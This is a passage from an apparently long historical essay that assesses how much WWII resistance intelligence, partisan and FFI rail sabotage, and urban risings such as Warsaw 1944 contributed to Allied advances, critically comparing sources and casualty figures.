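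Reports on the V-1's launching sites had a clearer effect. In 1943 Michel Hollard, who carried his network's reports into Switzerland himself, heard about strange building sites in northern France with concrete strips that pointed towards London. He got a draughtsman, André Comps, a job at one, and Comps copied the plans. Photographs taken that November confirmed the report, and interpreters then found more than 90 similar sites. Allied bombers wrecked most of them over the winter, and as Walker notes, the Germans never fired from them. The Germans built simpler ramps that were harder to see, and the first V-1s crossed the Channel a week after the Normandy landings.

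### Coastal defences in Normandy

In May 1942 René Duchez, a house painter in Caen, went to discuss wallpaper at an office of the Organisation Todt, which built Germany's fortifications. He saw a map of the defences planned for the Normandy coast, hid it behind a mirror and took it away a few days later. The map reached London by fishing boat in June. Richard Collier's *Ten thousand eyes*, which made the story famous, used archives but also many hours of interviews with survivors, so some details may be embellished.

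The map was out of date by 1944 because Field Marshal Erwin Rommel had strengthened the coast considerably from the end of 1943. The Allies gained more from Duchez's colleagues, who kept reporting new guns, minefields and the units that manned them. The Allies also gathered intelligence without the resistance. Low-flying aircraft photographed the beach obstacles, British swimmers collected sand to see whether it would bear tanks, and American code-breakers read a long description of the defences that the Japanese ambassador in Berlin had sent to Tokyo after touring them. Despite all these sources, the assault troops at Omaha beach did not know that a stronger division, the 352nd, had moved into the sector in March. Allied intelligence officers suspected it only days before the landing, too late to change the plan.

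Allied planners also feared that the Germans would destroy the large French networks just when the armies needed them most. AASSDN's *L'épopée des Jedburghs français* describes the result, the Sussex plan of March 1943. It called for parachuting pairs of French officers in civilian clothes, an observer and a radio operator, into likely battle areas north of the Loire.

### Norwegian ship-watchers

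Norwegians on the coast reported German warships by radio to Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, much as guerrillas in the Philippines later reported Japanese ships to the Americans. In May 1941 Viggo Axelssen, a merchant in Kristiansand, saw the battleship *Bismarck* steaming west, and a colleague radioed the news to London. A Swedish contact had already told the British naval attaché in Stockholm, and an RAF pilot photographed the ship near Bergen the next day. Because the three sources agreed, the Royal Navy could act quickly. It sank the *Bismarck* on 27 May, after losing the battlecruiser *Hood*.

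Ship-watchers were most useful when a ship stayed in one place. The *Tirpitz*, the *Bismarck*'s sister ship, spent long periods in northern fjords. Cloud and winter darkness hampered photography there, and a ship at anchor had little need to use its radio. Torstein Raaby, who worked for the road authority near Alta, secretly reported on the ship and the weather before British carrier aircraft damaged the *Tirpitz* in April 1944. Heavy bombers sank it that November.

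### Where the percentages come from

The most commonly quoted figure for the Polish share of Britain's intelligence reports is 48 per cent. Polish Heritage Society UK traces it to a summary that Churchill requested in May 1945, which the British government kept secret until 2005. According to the summary, 22,047 of the 45,770 reports received during the whole war came from Polish sources. Commander Wilfred Dunderdale, the SIS officer responsible for working with the Poles, drew it up. Some writers give 43 per cent and attribute it to the Anglo-Polish history of 2005. They describe it as the Polish share of reports from continental Europe, so it must rest on a different count.

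Both figures count reports, so a note about one train counts the same as an analysis of a rocket. They also leave out most code-breaking, since British code-breakers were reading tens of thousands of German messages a month by 1943. According to totals cited by Tebinka, the Poles sent Britain 7,351 intelligence reports, 966 reports about foreign agents and 29,510 items based on intercepted signals in 1944 alone. The sum, 37,827, is far more than Dunderdale's Polish total for the entire war, and 78 per cent of it came from signals, which shows how much the totals depend on the definition used.

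Some of the intelligence credited to Polish networks came from outside Poland. Polish officers founded the F2 network in France in 1940, but most of its later members were French, and AASSDN lists it among the great networks of the French resistance. Adding the Polish share of intelligence to the French share would therefore count F2's reports twice.

The best-known French figure is much weaker. D-Day Overlord's *French resistance in Normandy* attributes to General William Donovan, the head of OSS, the statement that the French Resistance supplied 80 per cent of the useful information during the landings, but it gives neither a date nor a document for the remark. Nobody can check the percentage without knowing which reports Donovan considered useful, and he seems unlikely to have included air photographs or decrypts.

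### What the Alliance network lost

Lamarque's Druids belonged to Alliance, one of the largest French networks working for SIS. Marie-Madeleine Fourcade led it for most of the war and gave her agents the names of animals, so the Germans called it Noah's Ark. About 3,000 people worked for Alliance, and 438 of them died. Many more went to prison or concentration camps. On the night of 1–2 September 1944, as Allied armies approached, the Germans murdered more than 100 of its members at the Natzweiler camp in Alsace. They shot Lamarque a week later. They had caught Rousseau in a trap in Brittany that spring, when she was on her way to a boat for England. She survived three camps.

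### Whether information was worth more than sabotage

Those losses were heavy, but they fell mainly on people who had chosen the risk. Spying brought fewer reprisals than sabotage, because the Germans rarely knew that someone had copied a drawing. Networks also needed far fewer flights than guerrillas, since a radio and some money could keep dozens of sources working for months. A good report could also direct a force far stronger than the network, as when Comps's drawings helped bombers wreck dozens of launching sites, none of which he could have damaged himself.

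Sceptics reply that decrypted signals often mattered more than agents' reports. The decrypts were certainly quicker and generally easier to trust, because the Germans were writing to one another, and agents could not have replaced them in the war against the U-boats. But Kochanski is comparing resisters' intelligence work with the other things they did, so her claim can be true even if the code-breakers contributed more than all the agents together.

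The doubts about reliability are more damaging. Britain had warnings about the rocket for more than three years before it investigated seriously. The Germans also built a huge long-range gun at Mimoyecques, near Calais, and by Walker's account the Allies discovered its purpose only when their troops captured the site. A true report had no military value if nobody believed it. The claim is convincing for the V-1 sites and the *Tirpitz*, where other evidence confirmed agents' reports and bombers were available. It is much weaker for Peenemünde, where the delay is uncertain and several kinds of source pointed to the same target.

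Resistance reports, even when accurate and believed, could free people only if an army, navy or air force acted on them, and the resisters did not make that decision. In 1941 Churchill and his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, used Polish reports and decrypts to warn Stalin of the German attack, but he disregarded the warnings. The Polish underground also told London in detail that the Germans were murdering the Jews of Poland. On 17 December 1942 the Allied governments publicly condemned the killings and promised to punish those responsible, but they sent no forces to stop them. The nearest Allied army was the Red Army, which was still fighting around Stalingrad. By the time it reached Warsaw in January 1945, the Germans had killed about 90 per cent of Poland's Jews.

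## Attacks behind the front in support of an advancing army

Saboteurs could see the damage they did to a railway, at least until it was repaired, whereas agents who reported gun positions seldom learned how their information was used. Resisters attacked German supply lines on the largest scale in the occupied Soviet Union in 1943 and 1944 and in France in the summer of 1944. In both places a powerful Allied army was fighting the same German forces from the front, so the effect of the attacks depends on how much sooner they allowed that army to advance.

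### Why a broken rail mattered

German armies in the east could not fight for long without trains. According to *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945* (2017), lorries could not support operations more than 300 to 400 kilometres from a railway. An army group needed about 75 trains a day for normal operations and over 100 in heavy fighting, but a restored double-track line usually carried only 24 a day in each direction. An infantry division filled 70 trains, so moving one took about three days even with no other traffic on the line. If saboteurs closed the line for 24 hours, they delayed either a third of a division or nearly 11,000 tonnes of supplies by a day.

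Troops could leave their trains and finish the journey by road, but this used fuel, wore out tanks and exposed the troops to air attack. Cutting telephone cables forced headquarters to send orders by radio, which the Allies could intercept and often decrypt.

The Germans also had to find men to guard the railways. Standing Well Back's *10,000 explosive attacks a night*, a blog post by an explosives specialist who calls himself a very amateur historian, reports that they once took reinforcements off their trains and posted them every 20 feet along a line to Minsk. That is about 260 men per mile, so they can't have kept it up for long or over much distance.

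The effects of rail sabotage wore off quickly. A crew with spare rails could mend a simple break within hours, although a blown bridge took far longer. If saboteurs cut a line a month before an offensive, the Germans could repair it and catch up on deliveries, but a cut the night before could keep a reserve division out of the most important days of the battle. Saboteurs therefore needed to know when the attack was coming, which only the attacking army could tell them.

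### From scattered soldiers to a force directed from Moscow

German intelligence officers assumed that Moscow had prepared for partisan warfare long before the invasion. HyperWar's *The War Behind The Front*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, finds no direct evidence of this in German documents. Stalin had stopped most such planning after 1937, and under Soviet doctrine the army would fight on enemy soil.

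The first orders to form partisan units went out on 29 June 1941, a week after the Germans invaded. The Communist Party, the army and the NKVD (the security police) all took part, and McTaggart describes them competing for control. Their recruits were party officials, factory workers and Red Army soldiers whom the German advance had left behind.

One of the best-documented early units began at a cardboard factory near Vitebsk, in eastern Belarus. The factory's director, Mihay Shmyrev, commanded it. He started with 23 employees and got his first weapons from retreating Soviet troops. By the last week of August he had 68 men, but he had lost almost 40 others, nearly all of them deserters or men he had expelled for cowardice. His detachment was probably one of the most effective in Belarus that year.

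Most Soviet partisans did worse. HDOT cites the historian Kenneth Slepyan, who found from Soviet wartime figures that the Germans had nearly destroyed the partisan movement by the end of 1941. In Ukraine, Soviet organisers had fielded about 30,000 partisans by early March 1942. Two months later, Moscow was in touch with only 1,918 who were still operating.

The partisan movement recovered because the Red Army had survived. Its winter offensive opened a gap in the German front near Vitebsk in February 1942, and weapons and organisers passed through it for months. In May, Moscow set up a Central Staff of the Partisan Movement under Panteleimon Ponomarenko, the party leader in Belarus. The staff sent radio operators, orders and growing quantities of supplies to partisan units by air.

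By June 1942 there were almost 70,000 partisans, according to Slepyan. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Partisans in the Forest* gives more than half a million by late 1943. That is probably too high, since Grenard estimates at most 500,000 for all three years of fighting. According to HyperWar's chapter, party records sometimes gave twice as many partisans as the Central Staff did, most likely because the party counted everyone it had recruited.

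A study in the CIA's files argues that the traditional picture of a population rising spontaneously has almost nothing to do with the Soviet partisans. This claim is fair for their command but not for their membership. In January 1943, 56,000 partisans were already operating in Belarus. Moscow dropped in about 1,900 specialists and commanders that year, but most of the new fighters were local people. Villagers fed them, sometimes willingly and sometimes at gunpoint. Moscow supplied the plan, the radios and much of the explosive. The Soviet partisans were therefore only partly an internal force, and least so in the large rail campaigns, which depended on timing set centrally.

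### The rail campaigns of 1943

The partisans had some effect on the battle of Kursk before it began. In the spring of 1943, while preparing their offensive there, the Germans sent the whole 18th Panzer Division and other units into the forests south of Bryansk for two weeks to hunt an estimated 3,000 to 3,500 partisans. The troops burned every village in the area. Weapons and Warfare notes that the partisans still made coordinated attacks on the railways three weeks after the operation ended.

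During the German offensive in early July, the partisans near the battlefield did very little. Left Horizons, a political website, cites German records of only two rail attacks in that period, followed by 220 demolitions on 22 July, when the Germans were retreating. Moscow then ordered a much wider campaign, Operation Rail War, which began on the night of 2–3 August. A second campaign, Operation Concert, ran from 19 September until about the end of October, while the Red Army was advancing on Smolensk and the river Dnieper.

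The table gives the main counts collected by Standing Well Back, with French figures for comparison. The numbers measure different things, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Period | Area | Attacks on railways | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1943 | Eastern front | At least 1,100 | Germans |
| Night of 2–3 August 1943 | Eastern front | 10,900 charges laid, over 8,000 exploded | Germans |
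| 3–4 August 1943 | Army Group Centre | 4,100 demolitions | Germans |
| 19 September–1 November 1943 | Belarus | 90,000 rails, 1,061 trains, 72 bridges | Partisans |
| October–November 1943 | France | Over 3,000 attempts | French police |
| 1 March–6 June 1944 | France | 1,800 | Not stated |
| Night of 19 June 1944 | Belarus | Over 9,500 | Not stated |

The largest count for a single night, 10,900 charges, comes from the Germans, who had no reason to exaggerate the partisans' attacks. The effect of these explosions on German supplies is much harder to establish. By one estimate, Operation Concert cut German rail movements by 35 to 40 per cent, but the basis for this figure is unclear.

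In October 1943 the Red Army broke through at Nevel, and Field Marshal Georg von Küchler, who commanded Army Group North, wanted two more reserve divisions for a counter-attack. According to the historian Earl Ziemke, partisans had disrupted the railways so badly that the divisions had to go to Pskov, 130 miles to the north, and continue by lorry. Küchler did not have enough lorries. On 9 October he decided to wait, and the Germans never closed the gap.

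Locomotives were a better target than rails, and Ilya Starinov, the Soviet army's leading specialist in mines, later criticised the rail campaigns for this reason. The Germans could take spare rails from sidings and minor lines, but they were always short of engines. Soviet railwaymen had driven most of their engines east in 1941, so Germany had captured about 40 per cent of the Soviet network but only 15 per cent of its locomotives. A mine under a moving train could destroy an engine as well as a length of track. Moscow, however, set targets for the number of rails destroyed, and a commander who needed to report a large number could blow up a quiet branch line more safely than he could derail a train on a guarded one.

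Traffic figures suggest that the attacks before the summer of 1943 did no lasting damage overall. An average of about 48 trains a day crossed from Poland into the occupied Soviet lands in the last weeks of 1941, rising to 108 in 1942 and 124 in the first twenty weeks of 1943. The Germans were rebuilding the lines faster than the partisans could wreck them. The figures stop before the two big campaigns, so they can't show whether the partisans reversed the trend later in the year.

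### The demolitions before the offensive in Belarus

By the summer of 1944 the partisans had learned to time their attacks. According to Weapons and Warfare's *The legendary First World War and Russian Civil War partisan cavalry*, when the Red Army attacked near Leningrad in January, the partisans waited to attack until the Germans had sent almost all their security troops to the front. On the night of 19 June they struck across Belarus, just before the Soviet offensive Operation Bagration, which would destroy most of Army Group Centre. By one count, they carried out 40,000 demolitions over five nights.

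ShoutWiki's *Operation Bagration* says that the Germans cleared many of the charges but that the disruption was still considerable. Postwar German accounts describe stoppages of a day or two on the main lines. Repair crews had about three days before the main Soviet attack began on 22 and 23 June. The most likely reason for the gap between the sabotage and the offensive is that Soviet supply trains ran late, and Stalin postponed the attack after the partisans had received their date.

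Even so, a short stoppage could do serious harm, because the German railways in Belarus had no capacity to spare. Army Group Centre already had to choose that month whether to bring up ammunition or reinforcements. The partisans had helped cause this shortage, but so had Germany's failure to build enough track across eastern Poland.

The demolitions were still a secondary cause of the German collapse. The German high command had expected the main blow further south and had moved troops there, so Army Group Centre had few reserves for the partisans to delay. Once the front broke, partisans hunted down German soldiers trapped behind it, which freed Soviet units to keep advancing.

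### Partisan claims and German losses

In February 1946 Ponomarenko told reporters in Moscow that more than 300,000 partisans in Belarus had killed 500,000 Germans, according to the Evening Star's *Russian Partisans* (1946). Historians who use German records usually estimate that partisans inflicted tens of thousands of losses on the Germans and their helpers across the whole occupied Soviet Union. The Germans counted 59 of their own dead in Operation Cottbus, a month-long sweep through partisan country, and Ponomarenko's total is more than 8,000 times that number.

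Ponomarenko said that the partisans had wrecked 2,000 trains in three months of 1943, or about 22 a day. In January of that year, about 87 trains a day were crossing the border into the central sector. If partisans had destroyed trains at a quarter of that rate, Army Group Centre would have run out of engines and wagons within weeks. The claim is easier to believe if "wrecked" included trains that were derailed or had an engine out of service for a few days.

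Claims about single battles could be just as inaccurate. An account of a German operation in January 1943, discussed on the website Military Review, put German losses at over a thousand men, but the German commander, General Max von Schenckendorff, reported 20 killed and 79 wounded. Soviet histories credited Shmyrev's detachment with 27 raids and 200 Germans killed in August and September 1941. HyperWar compared these figures with two diaries that the Germans captured from the detachment's officers, and neither the diaries nor German records support them.

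Some of the exaggeration was honest error. Partisans usually attacked at night and left at once, so they had to guess what a mine or an ambush had done. Two units might both report the same train. But commanders also knew that reporting large numbers brought medals and more supplies, and officials in Moscow had reasons of their own to pass the numbers upward. When Shmyrev's men raided the town of Surazh in September 1941, the Soviet Information Bureau published a press release when the fighting had barely ended.

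Saboteurs are also easily credited with damage they did not cause. A group in the railway yards at Orsha claimed to have crippled almost 200 locomotives between December 1941 and February 1942. By February, at least 70 per cent of the German engines in the east had stopped working anyway, because the Germans had too few heated sheds to protect them from the cold.

German figures also have weaknesses. Casualty reports often left out local auxiliaries, who did much of the guarding and suffered many of the deaths. A group of former German generals wrote the US Department of the Army's *Rear Area Security in Russia* (1951), and they had an obvious interest in blaming their defeat on an enemy behind their lines. Counts of broken track are the most trustworthy evidence from either side, because German railwaymen had to know exactly where the breaks were to repair them.

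### The French sabotage plans

The French plans were smaller in scale than the Soviet ones but similar in timing and outside direction. HyperWar, in another volume of the official history, describes how General Dwight Eisenhower's headquarters stepped up its efforts to organise and direct resistance in the spring of 1944. Planners in London had worked with French railwaymen and telephone engineers on lists of targets. Plan Vert covered the railways, Plan Violet the telephone and telegraph cables, and Plan Tortue the roads that German reinforcements would use. French saboteurs already knew the railways well. Kocher and Monteiro found that the saboteurs' attacks had clustered along double-track lines.

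On the evening of 5 June the BBC broadcast the coded phrases that set the plans in motion. Allied headquarters alerted every region at once so that the Germans could not work out where the landing would be. This protected the invasion but brought out guerrillas hundreds of kilometres from the nearest Allied soldier. Five days later General Marie-Pierre Koenig, who commanded the French Forces of the Interior (FFI) from London, told them to slow down because he couldn't supply them. By then many groups had shown themselves and could not easily go back into hiding.

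The most commonly given figure for the first night is about 950 successful rail cuts out of 1,050 planned. Standing Well Back gives only 486 attacks around the time of the landings. The higher total may include every separate break and the lower one only the attacks reported to London, but the difference is large enough to make the higher figure doubtful. Both numbers are far below the Soviet figure for one night. France also had much better roads, so German units in Normandy depended less on trains than those in Belarus.

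Plan Violet, under which resisters dug up the cables that German garrisons relied on, may have been more useful than its modest fame suggests. With cables cut, some of the traffic moved to radio, where British code-breakers could often read it. Bombs also broke cables, so nobody can say how many of the messages read in Britain in June 1944 were sent by radio because of sabotage.

### Bombers and saboteurs on the same railways

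Allied bombers had been attacking the French and Belgian railways since March. Standing Well Back reports that rail traffic in France fell by about 60 per cent between 1 March and 6 June, and lists 2,400 railway targets hit from the air and 1,800 acts of sabotage. According to the American official history of the Normandy campaign, saboteurs damaged 808 locomotives in the first three months of 1944, compared with 387 for aircraft. In April and May, as the invasion approached, aircraft damaged 1,437 and saboteurs 292.

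Bombers could also destroy things that a few people with plastic explosive could not. By the day of the landings they had brought down nearly all the railway bridges over the Seine between Paris and the sea. They wrecked repair sheds and marshalling yards too, so a train delayed by a broken rail might have no engine when the line reopened. Even without the resistance, the air attacks would probably have caused most of the shortage of trains in northern France.

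The bombing killed thousands of French civilians, many of them in streets beside the rail yards. Explosives laid on the track rarely killed anyone living nearby, although they could bring reprisals. Resisters also sabotaged places that bombers seldom attacked. They did a larger share of the damage south of the Loire in particular, and one of the strongest German reserve divisions set out for Normandy from there.

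### What delayed the Das Reich division

The 2nd SS Panzer Division, Das Reich, had about 15,000 men and was resting and refitting around Montauban, north of Toulouse, when the Allies landed in Normandy. In good conditions it could have reached the front in a few days, but most of the division took more than two weeks, and some tanks took longer.

Saboteurs caused part of this delay before the division moved. Railwaymen and SOE agents had replaced the axle oil in the flat wagons meant to carry its tanks with an abrasive grease that ruined the bearings. Many tanks therefore started north on their own tracks, which wore them out quickly, and the division ran short of spare parts and fuel. Along the road, small groups of resisters felled trees and opened fire from cover. Each ambush held up a column for a few hours at most, and the resisters often lost more people than the Germans did.

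The largest delay came from German orders for the division to first suppress the resistance around Tulle and Limoges. Guerrillas had seized Tulle on 7 and 8 June. The division's soldiers hanged 99 men there on 9 June and murdered the people of Oradour-sur-Glane the next day. Most of the division turned towards Normandy only after this. Allied aircraft then delayed it further. They had already broken the bridges over the Loire, and on 11 June British bombers burned fuel trains at Châtellerault that British special forces had located with local help.

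Foot gives SOE's networks much of the credit for the late arrival. Max Hastings, who wrote a history of the march, thinks that the decision to use an armoured division against guerrillas delayed the Germans more than the ambushes did. Hastings is more convincing about what happened on the road. But the Germans would not have given that order without the rising in the Limousin, so the resistance indirectly caused that delay too. The resistance's actions also led to terrible suffering, mostly among townspeople and villagers.

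The delay was valuable because the Allies were still bringing troops ashore. Still, there is little reason to think Das Reich could have driven them off the beaches, since several other armoured divisions reached Normandy during June and none of them broke through to the coast.

### The defeat on the Vercors plateau

The Vercors is a high limestone plateau near Grenoble, with steep cliffs and few roads. In 1942, resisters proposed using it as a base for Allied paratroops, who would land there during an invasion of southern France and attack the Germans from behind. Officials in London and Algiers approved the idea but never turned it into a firm military plan.

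After the BBC messages of June 1944, volunteers went up to the Vercors plateau until it held about 4,000 fighters. They closed the roads, raised the French flag and on 3 July proclaimed a free republic. American bombers dropped hundreds of containers there on Bastille Day, 14 July, but these held no mountain guns or heavy mortars. No paratroops came, and the Allied landing in southern France was still a month away.

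On 21 July some 10,000 German troops attacked up the roads and passes. Others landed in gliders at the village of Vassieux, beside the airstrip the resisters were building for Allied planes. The defence broke within three days. About 640 resisters and 200 civilians died, and the Germans shot wounded men sheltering in a cave. The resistance leaders on the plateau had radioed Algiers that they would regard those responsible as criminals and cowards if no help came.

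The resisters had made two mistakes that Soviet partisans had mostly learned to avoid. They held ground against troops with artillery and aircraft, and they did so weeks before an Allied army could reach them. The Allies shared the blame because they had encouraged the plan and sent enough weapons to draw an attack but too few to stop it. The Germans had to use much of a reserve division against the plateau, but it was weak and unlikely to be sent to Normandy.

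### The south-west after the landing in Provence

The Allies landed in Provence on 15 August, while other Allied forces were closing around the German army in Normandy. The German garrisons on the Atlantic coast and near the Pyrenees now risked being cut off, and Hitler ordered most of them to withdraw. They left Toulouse on 19 and 20 August and Bordeaux a week later. Resisters took over these cities, in some places after fighting the German rearguard, although no Allied army had come near.

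The large German garrisons in southwestern France left when they did because of two Allied armies, one in Normandy and one on the Mediterranean, although the region is sometimes said to have liberated itself. Resisters controlled much of the countryside by then, and they captured smaller garrisons whose roads out were closed. They also surrounded the troops Hitler had ordered to stay, at La Rochelle and around the mouth of the Gironde, but could not capture them. Royan fell in April 1945 after heavy bombing and an assault by French troops with tanks and artillery. La Rochelle surrendered with Germany in May.

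General Botho Elster's retreat shows both what the resisters could do and the limits of their power. He was leading a column from the south-west towards Germany, mostly on foot. Guerrillas blocked bridges and shot at stragglers, and Allied aircraft attacked the column in daylight. By mid-September he was trapped south of the Loire with almost 20,000 men. He agreed to surrender, but only to the Americans, and his men kept their weapons for defence against the French until they reached American lines.

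### Were the French worth fifteen divisions?

Eisenhower is supposed to have said that the French Resistance was worth fifteen divisions. In the more cautious version that French writers usually quote, his headquarters estimated that the FFI's help was worth fifteen infantry divisions "at times" and had speeded the advance. Writers usually repeat the quotation without citing a document that shows who made the estimate, or how.

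Statements that are easier to trace contain no such number. In his memoir *Crusade in Europe* (1948), quoted on Quotewise, Eisenhower wrote that without French help the liberation of France "would have consumed a much longer time" and cost more lives. A wartime declaration in Oorlogsbronnen's *General Eisenhower. General Dwight D* credits the FFI with contributing directly to the success in Normandy by disorganising German transport. Eisenhower had practical reasons to praise the FFI in public in the summer of 1944. The Germans were shooting captured resisters as bandits, and he wanted resisters treated as soldiers under his command. He also needed good relations with de Gaulle, and HyperWar's *Relations With the French, June-September 1944* lists the command of the Resistance among the issues between the two men.

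The comparison with fifteen divisions does not hold for fighting strength. Fifteen American infantry divisions had about 210,000 men, with artillery, lorries and radios. In June 1944 perhaps 16,000 guerrillas in the French countryside were armed, little more than one division, and in the battle for the Vercors 4,000 of them could not hold their position for long against regular troops.

It might instead refer to the number of Germans kept away from the front. *Time* reported during the campaign that the FFI was holding ten German divisions in the interior. That figure must include many units that were guarding the southern coast against a landing and would have stayed there even if there had been no resistance. William Casey, who had directed American agents in Europe during the war, wrote in *Letter to (Sanitized) from William J. Casey* that resistance armies in Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands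 and Belgium also tied up German forces. But Germany kept its huge garrison in Norway mainly because Hitler feared an Allied invasion.

The figure of fifteen divisions is most defensible in a third sense, as a measure of the work the FFI did that Eisenhower would otherwise have given to regular troops. In August, resisters in Brittany guarded bridges and roads and rounded up Germans whom the American tanks had bypassed. Further east they watched the Loire while General George Patton's army drove towards Paris with its southern flank almost open. Without them and the aircraft that patrolled the same flank, Patton would have had to leave divisions behind. Two or three divisions, rather than fifteen, seems a reasonable guess for these tasks.

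### How much sooner the armies advanced

Neither movement could have removed the Germans without an army. By the end of 1943 partisans claimed to control about 60 per cent of Belarus, yet the Germans held Minsk and every important railway junction until the Red Army arrived the next summer.

The effect on the speed of the advance is harder to measure, and a comparison within the Soviet Union suggests that it was smaller than the partisans claimed. They were strongest in Belarus and the neighbouring parts of Russia and much weaker in most of Ukraine. Between the summer of 1943 and the spring of 1944 the Red Army advanced from Kharkov almost to the Carpathians, where there were fewer partisans. In Belarus, where Operation Concert had wrecked tens of thousands of rails, the front hardly moved between October and June. Stalin had put his strongest forces in the south, and the open steppe suited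 tanks better than the Belarusian forests and marshes. Because of these differences, the comparison does not prove that sabotage was useless, but it does show that strength at the front mattered far more.

Sabotage did not break the deadlock in Normandy either. Saboteurs and bombers prevented the Germans from massing their reserves quickly, which probably made the beachhead safer in its first fortnight. But despite late trains and cut cables, the Germans held the Allies to a narrow strip of coast for seven weeks. The Allies broke out at the end of July because they had worn down the German divisions and concentrated a huge bombardment on a short stretch of front.

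Resisters saved the most time once the Germans were retreating. After the landing in Provence, a small American armoured force drove north through the Alps, where resisters held many of the roads and could tell it which were clear. American infantry following behind entered Grenoble on 22 August, a week after the landing and far ahead of the Allied timetable. The main German force in the south was withdrawing up the Rhône valley to the west, so the Americans would have taken the city soon anyway. A month earlier, with no Allied troops in southern France, the fighters on the plateau above Grenoble had held out for less than a week against the Germans.

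## Risings that depended on an approaching army

People who seized a city could not scatter when the Germans attacked in strength, as guerrillas in the hills could. They had to defend streets full of civilians against tanks and artillery. They usually had only a few days' ammunition and needed an Allied army to reach them before it ran out. If they rose too early, the Germans had time to destroy them, but if they waited too long, the army would take the city without them and its leaders would have little reason to consult them about who governed it. They also had to guess whether the army could reach them and whether its leaders wanted it to.

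### Operation Tempest and the arrests at Wilno

By late 1943 the Home Army's commander, General Tadeusz Bór-Komorowski, no longer expected Germany to collapse before the Red Army entered Poland, and he prepared Operation Tempest in place of a single national rising. According to the Holocaust Historical Society's *Warsaw Rising 1944*, Home Army units would attack the retreating Germans from the rear, zone by zone, as the front moved west. Officials loyal to the government-in-exile would then come out of hiding and receive the Soviet troops as hosts. The plan originally left out Warsaw, and the Home Army sent weapons from the city to its units further east.

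An early rising of this kind took place in Wilno (now Vilnius, in Lithuania). The Red Army was advancing so fast that the local Polish commander, Colonel Aleksander Krzyżanowski, attacked a day early, on 7 July 1944, with 4,000 to 5,000 tired men. German fire stopped them almost at once. Soviet tanks arrived around midday, and the Poles fought beside them until the German garrison surrendered on 13 July. Three days later, Soviet officers invited Krzyżanowski to sign an agreement on equipping his troops, but arrested him instead. Soviet forces then captured more than 5,700 of his soldiers and deported many of them to Russia.

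British and American officials did little about such arrests. According to *Policy of The Soviet Union towards The Warsaw Uprising* (Tebinka, 2014), they thought the real test of Soviet intentions would come further west, in territory that Stalin did not claim, which included Warsaw.

### The order to rise

In late July, Soviet tanks were approaching Warsaw from the east and battered German units were retreating through it. The Soviet Union had just set up a communist-led committee to govern liberated Poland. Bór-Komorowski and his colleagues wanted to hold the capital when the Red Army entered. They feared that if they did nothing, Soviet propagandists would call the Home Army useless or accuse it of helping the Germans. They also feared that the Germans would round up their fighters, because almost nobody had reported when the German governor ordered 100,000 residents to dig fortifications.

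On 29 July a Polish-language station in Moscow called on the people of Warsaw to fight. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, later denied that Soviet radio had made this appeal, but the text survives. The historian Jan Ciechanowski, who fought in the rising, concluded that the broadcasts had very little influence on the men who ordered it.

A mistaken report influenced the timing of the Warsaw rising. On 31 July 1944 the Home Army's leaders initially decided not to start the rising the next day. At about 5.30 that afternoon Colonel Antoni Chruściel, the commander in Warsaw, told them that Soviet tanks were entering Praga, the part of the city east of the Vistula. Bór-Komorowski, the Home Army's commander, then ordered the rising for 5 p.m. on 1 August. His intelligence chief arrived soon afterwards and reported that the Germans were counter-attacking, but Bór-Komorowski thought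 it was too late to recall the order. About three hours after he gave it, Stanisław Mikołajczyk, the prime minister of the government-in-exile, who was in Moscow for talks, told Soviet officials that a rising was possible.

The Home Army's leaders expected to fight for only a few days, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Warsaw Uprising*, which puts the army's strength in the city at about 45,000. Tebinka counts about 20,000 who began the fighting. They had 25,000 grenades and about one firearm for every six fighters: some 1,000 rifles, 1,750 pistols, 360 submachine guns and assault rifles, and seven heavy machine guns. The Germans had about 11,000 troops in the garrison and 5,700 police and SS men, with tanks, aircraft and several hundred concrete bunkers.

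### Sixty-three days

On the first evening the Poles captured much of the city west of the river, including the main post office and the power station. They failed to take the bridges or the airfields, and their units in different districts could not link up. According to *The Warsaw Uprising 1944*, the Poles held the most ground on 5 August, just as German reinforcements were arriving. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had ordered these troops to kill every inhabitant and level the city.

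SS and police units under Heinz Reinefarth attacked through the western district of Wola to reopen the roads to the bridges. Squads behind the leading troops went from house to house, shot the people they found and burned the bodies. They murdered about 40,000 men, women and children between 5 and 7 August, according to the museum's *Warsaw Polish Uprising*. Other estimates for Wola and neighbouring Ochota range from 20,000 to 100,000. The massacres gave the Poles no reason to surrender, and German commanders later began to seek terms.

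The Poles held the Old Town under bombing and shellfire until the end of August, when thousands of people escaped through the sewers. In the city centre, residents lived mainly on barley from a captured brewery, ground in coffee mills. They dug more than 90 wells after the water supply failed. From 8 to 10 September, the two sides let about 20,000 civilians leave while they discussed a surrender.

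Then the Red Army attacked Praga, and the Poles broke off the talks. Zaremba (1947) recalls in *The Warsaw Commune* that the gunfire across the river made people hope that help was close and that they had to hold out only a few more days. The Soviet attack therefore probably prolonged the rising by about three weeks but did not save it. The Home Army surrendered on 2 October. The Germans agreed to treat its soldiers as prisoners of war, as Britain and the United States had demanded in a joint declaration on 30 August.

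About 16,000 Polish fighters and 150,000 to 200,000 civilians had died. The number of German dead is much less certain. Polish historians long used 17,000, which they attributed to the German commander, Erich von dem Bach. Several now accept about 2,000, from a 1962 German study.

The Germans expelled everyone still in Warsaw, sent about 90,000 of them to forced labour and 60,000 to concentration camps, and then burned and blew up the city street by street. By January 1945 about 85 per cent of its buildings were in ruins. The fighting had destroyed 25 per cent of the city's buildings and the demolition squads another 35 per cent. The other 25 per cent had been destroyed in the siege of 1939 and the ghetto rising of 1943.

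### The airlift and the Soviet airfields

Polish, British and South African crews flew supplies to Warsaw from southern Italy, more than 1,300 kilometres away. They flew over the city at night, without fighter escort, as low as 30 to 90 metres, while smoke and fires hid the signals. Estimates of what they dropped between 4 August and 21 September range from 104 to 239 tons, and the Home Army recovered less than half. The Allies lost about 41 aircraft and 360 airmen in the airlift, including a later American flight.

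Soviet airfields were much closer to Warsaw. On 9 August Mikołajczyk asked Stalin to drop grenades, small arms and ammunition. In the Polish record of the meeting, *Conversation Between Mikolajczyk and Stalin* (Wilson Center, 1944), Stalin at first doubts that weapons would reach the right hands, then calls a drop "an easy thing to do" and promises to try. Soviet aircraft brought no supplies for another five weeks.

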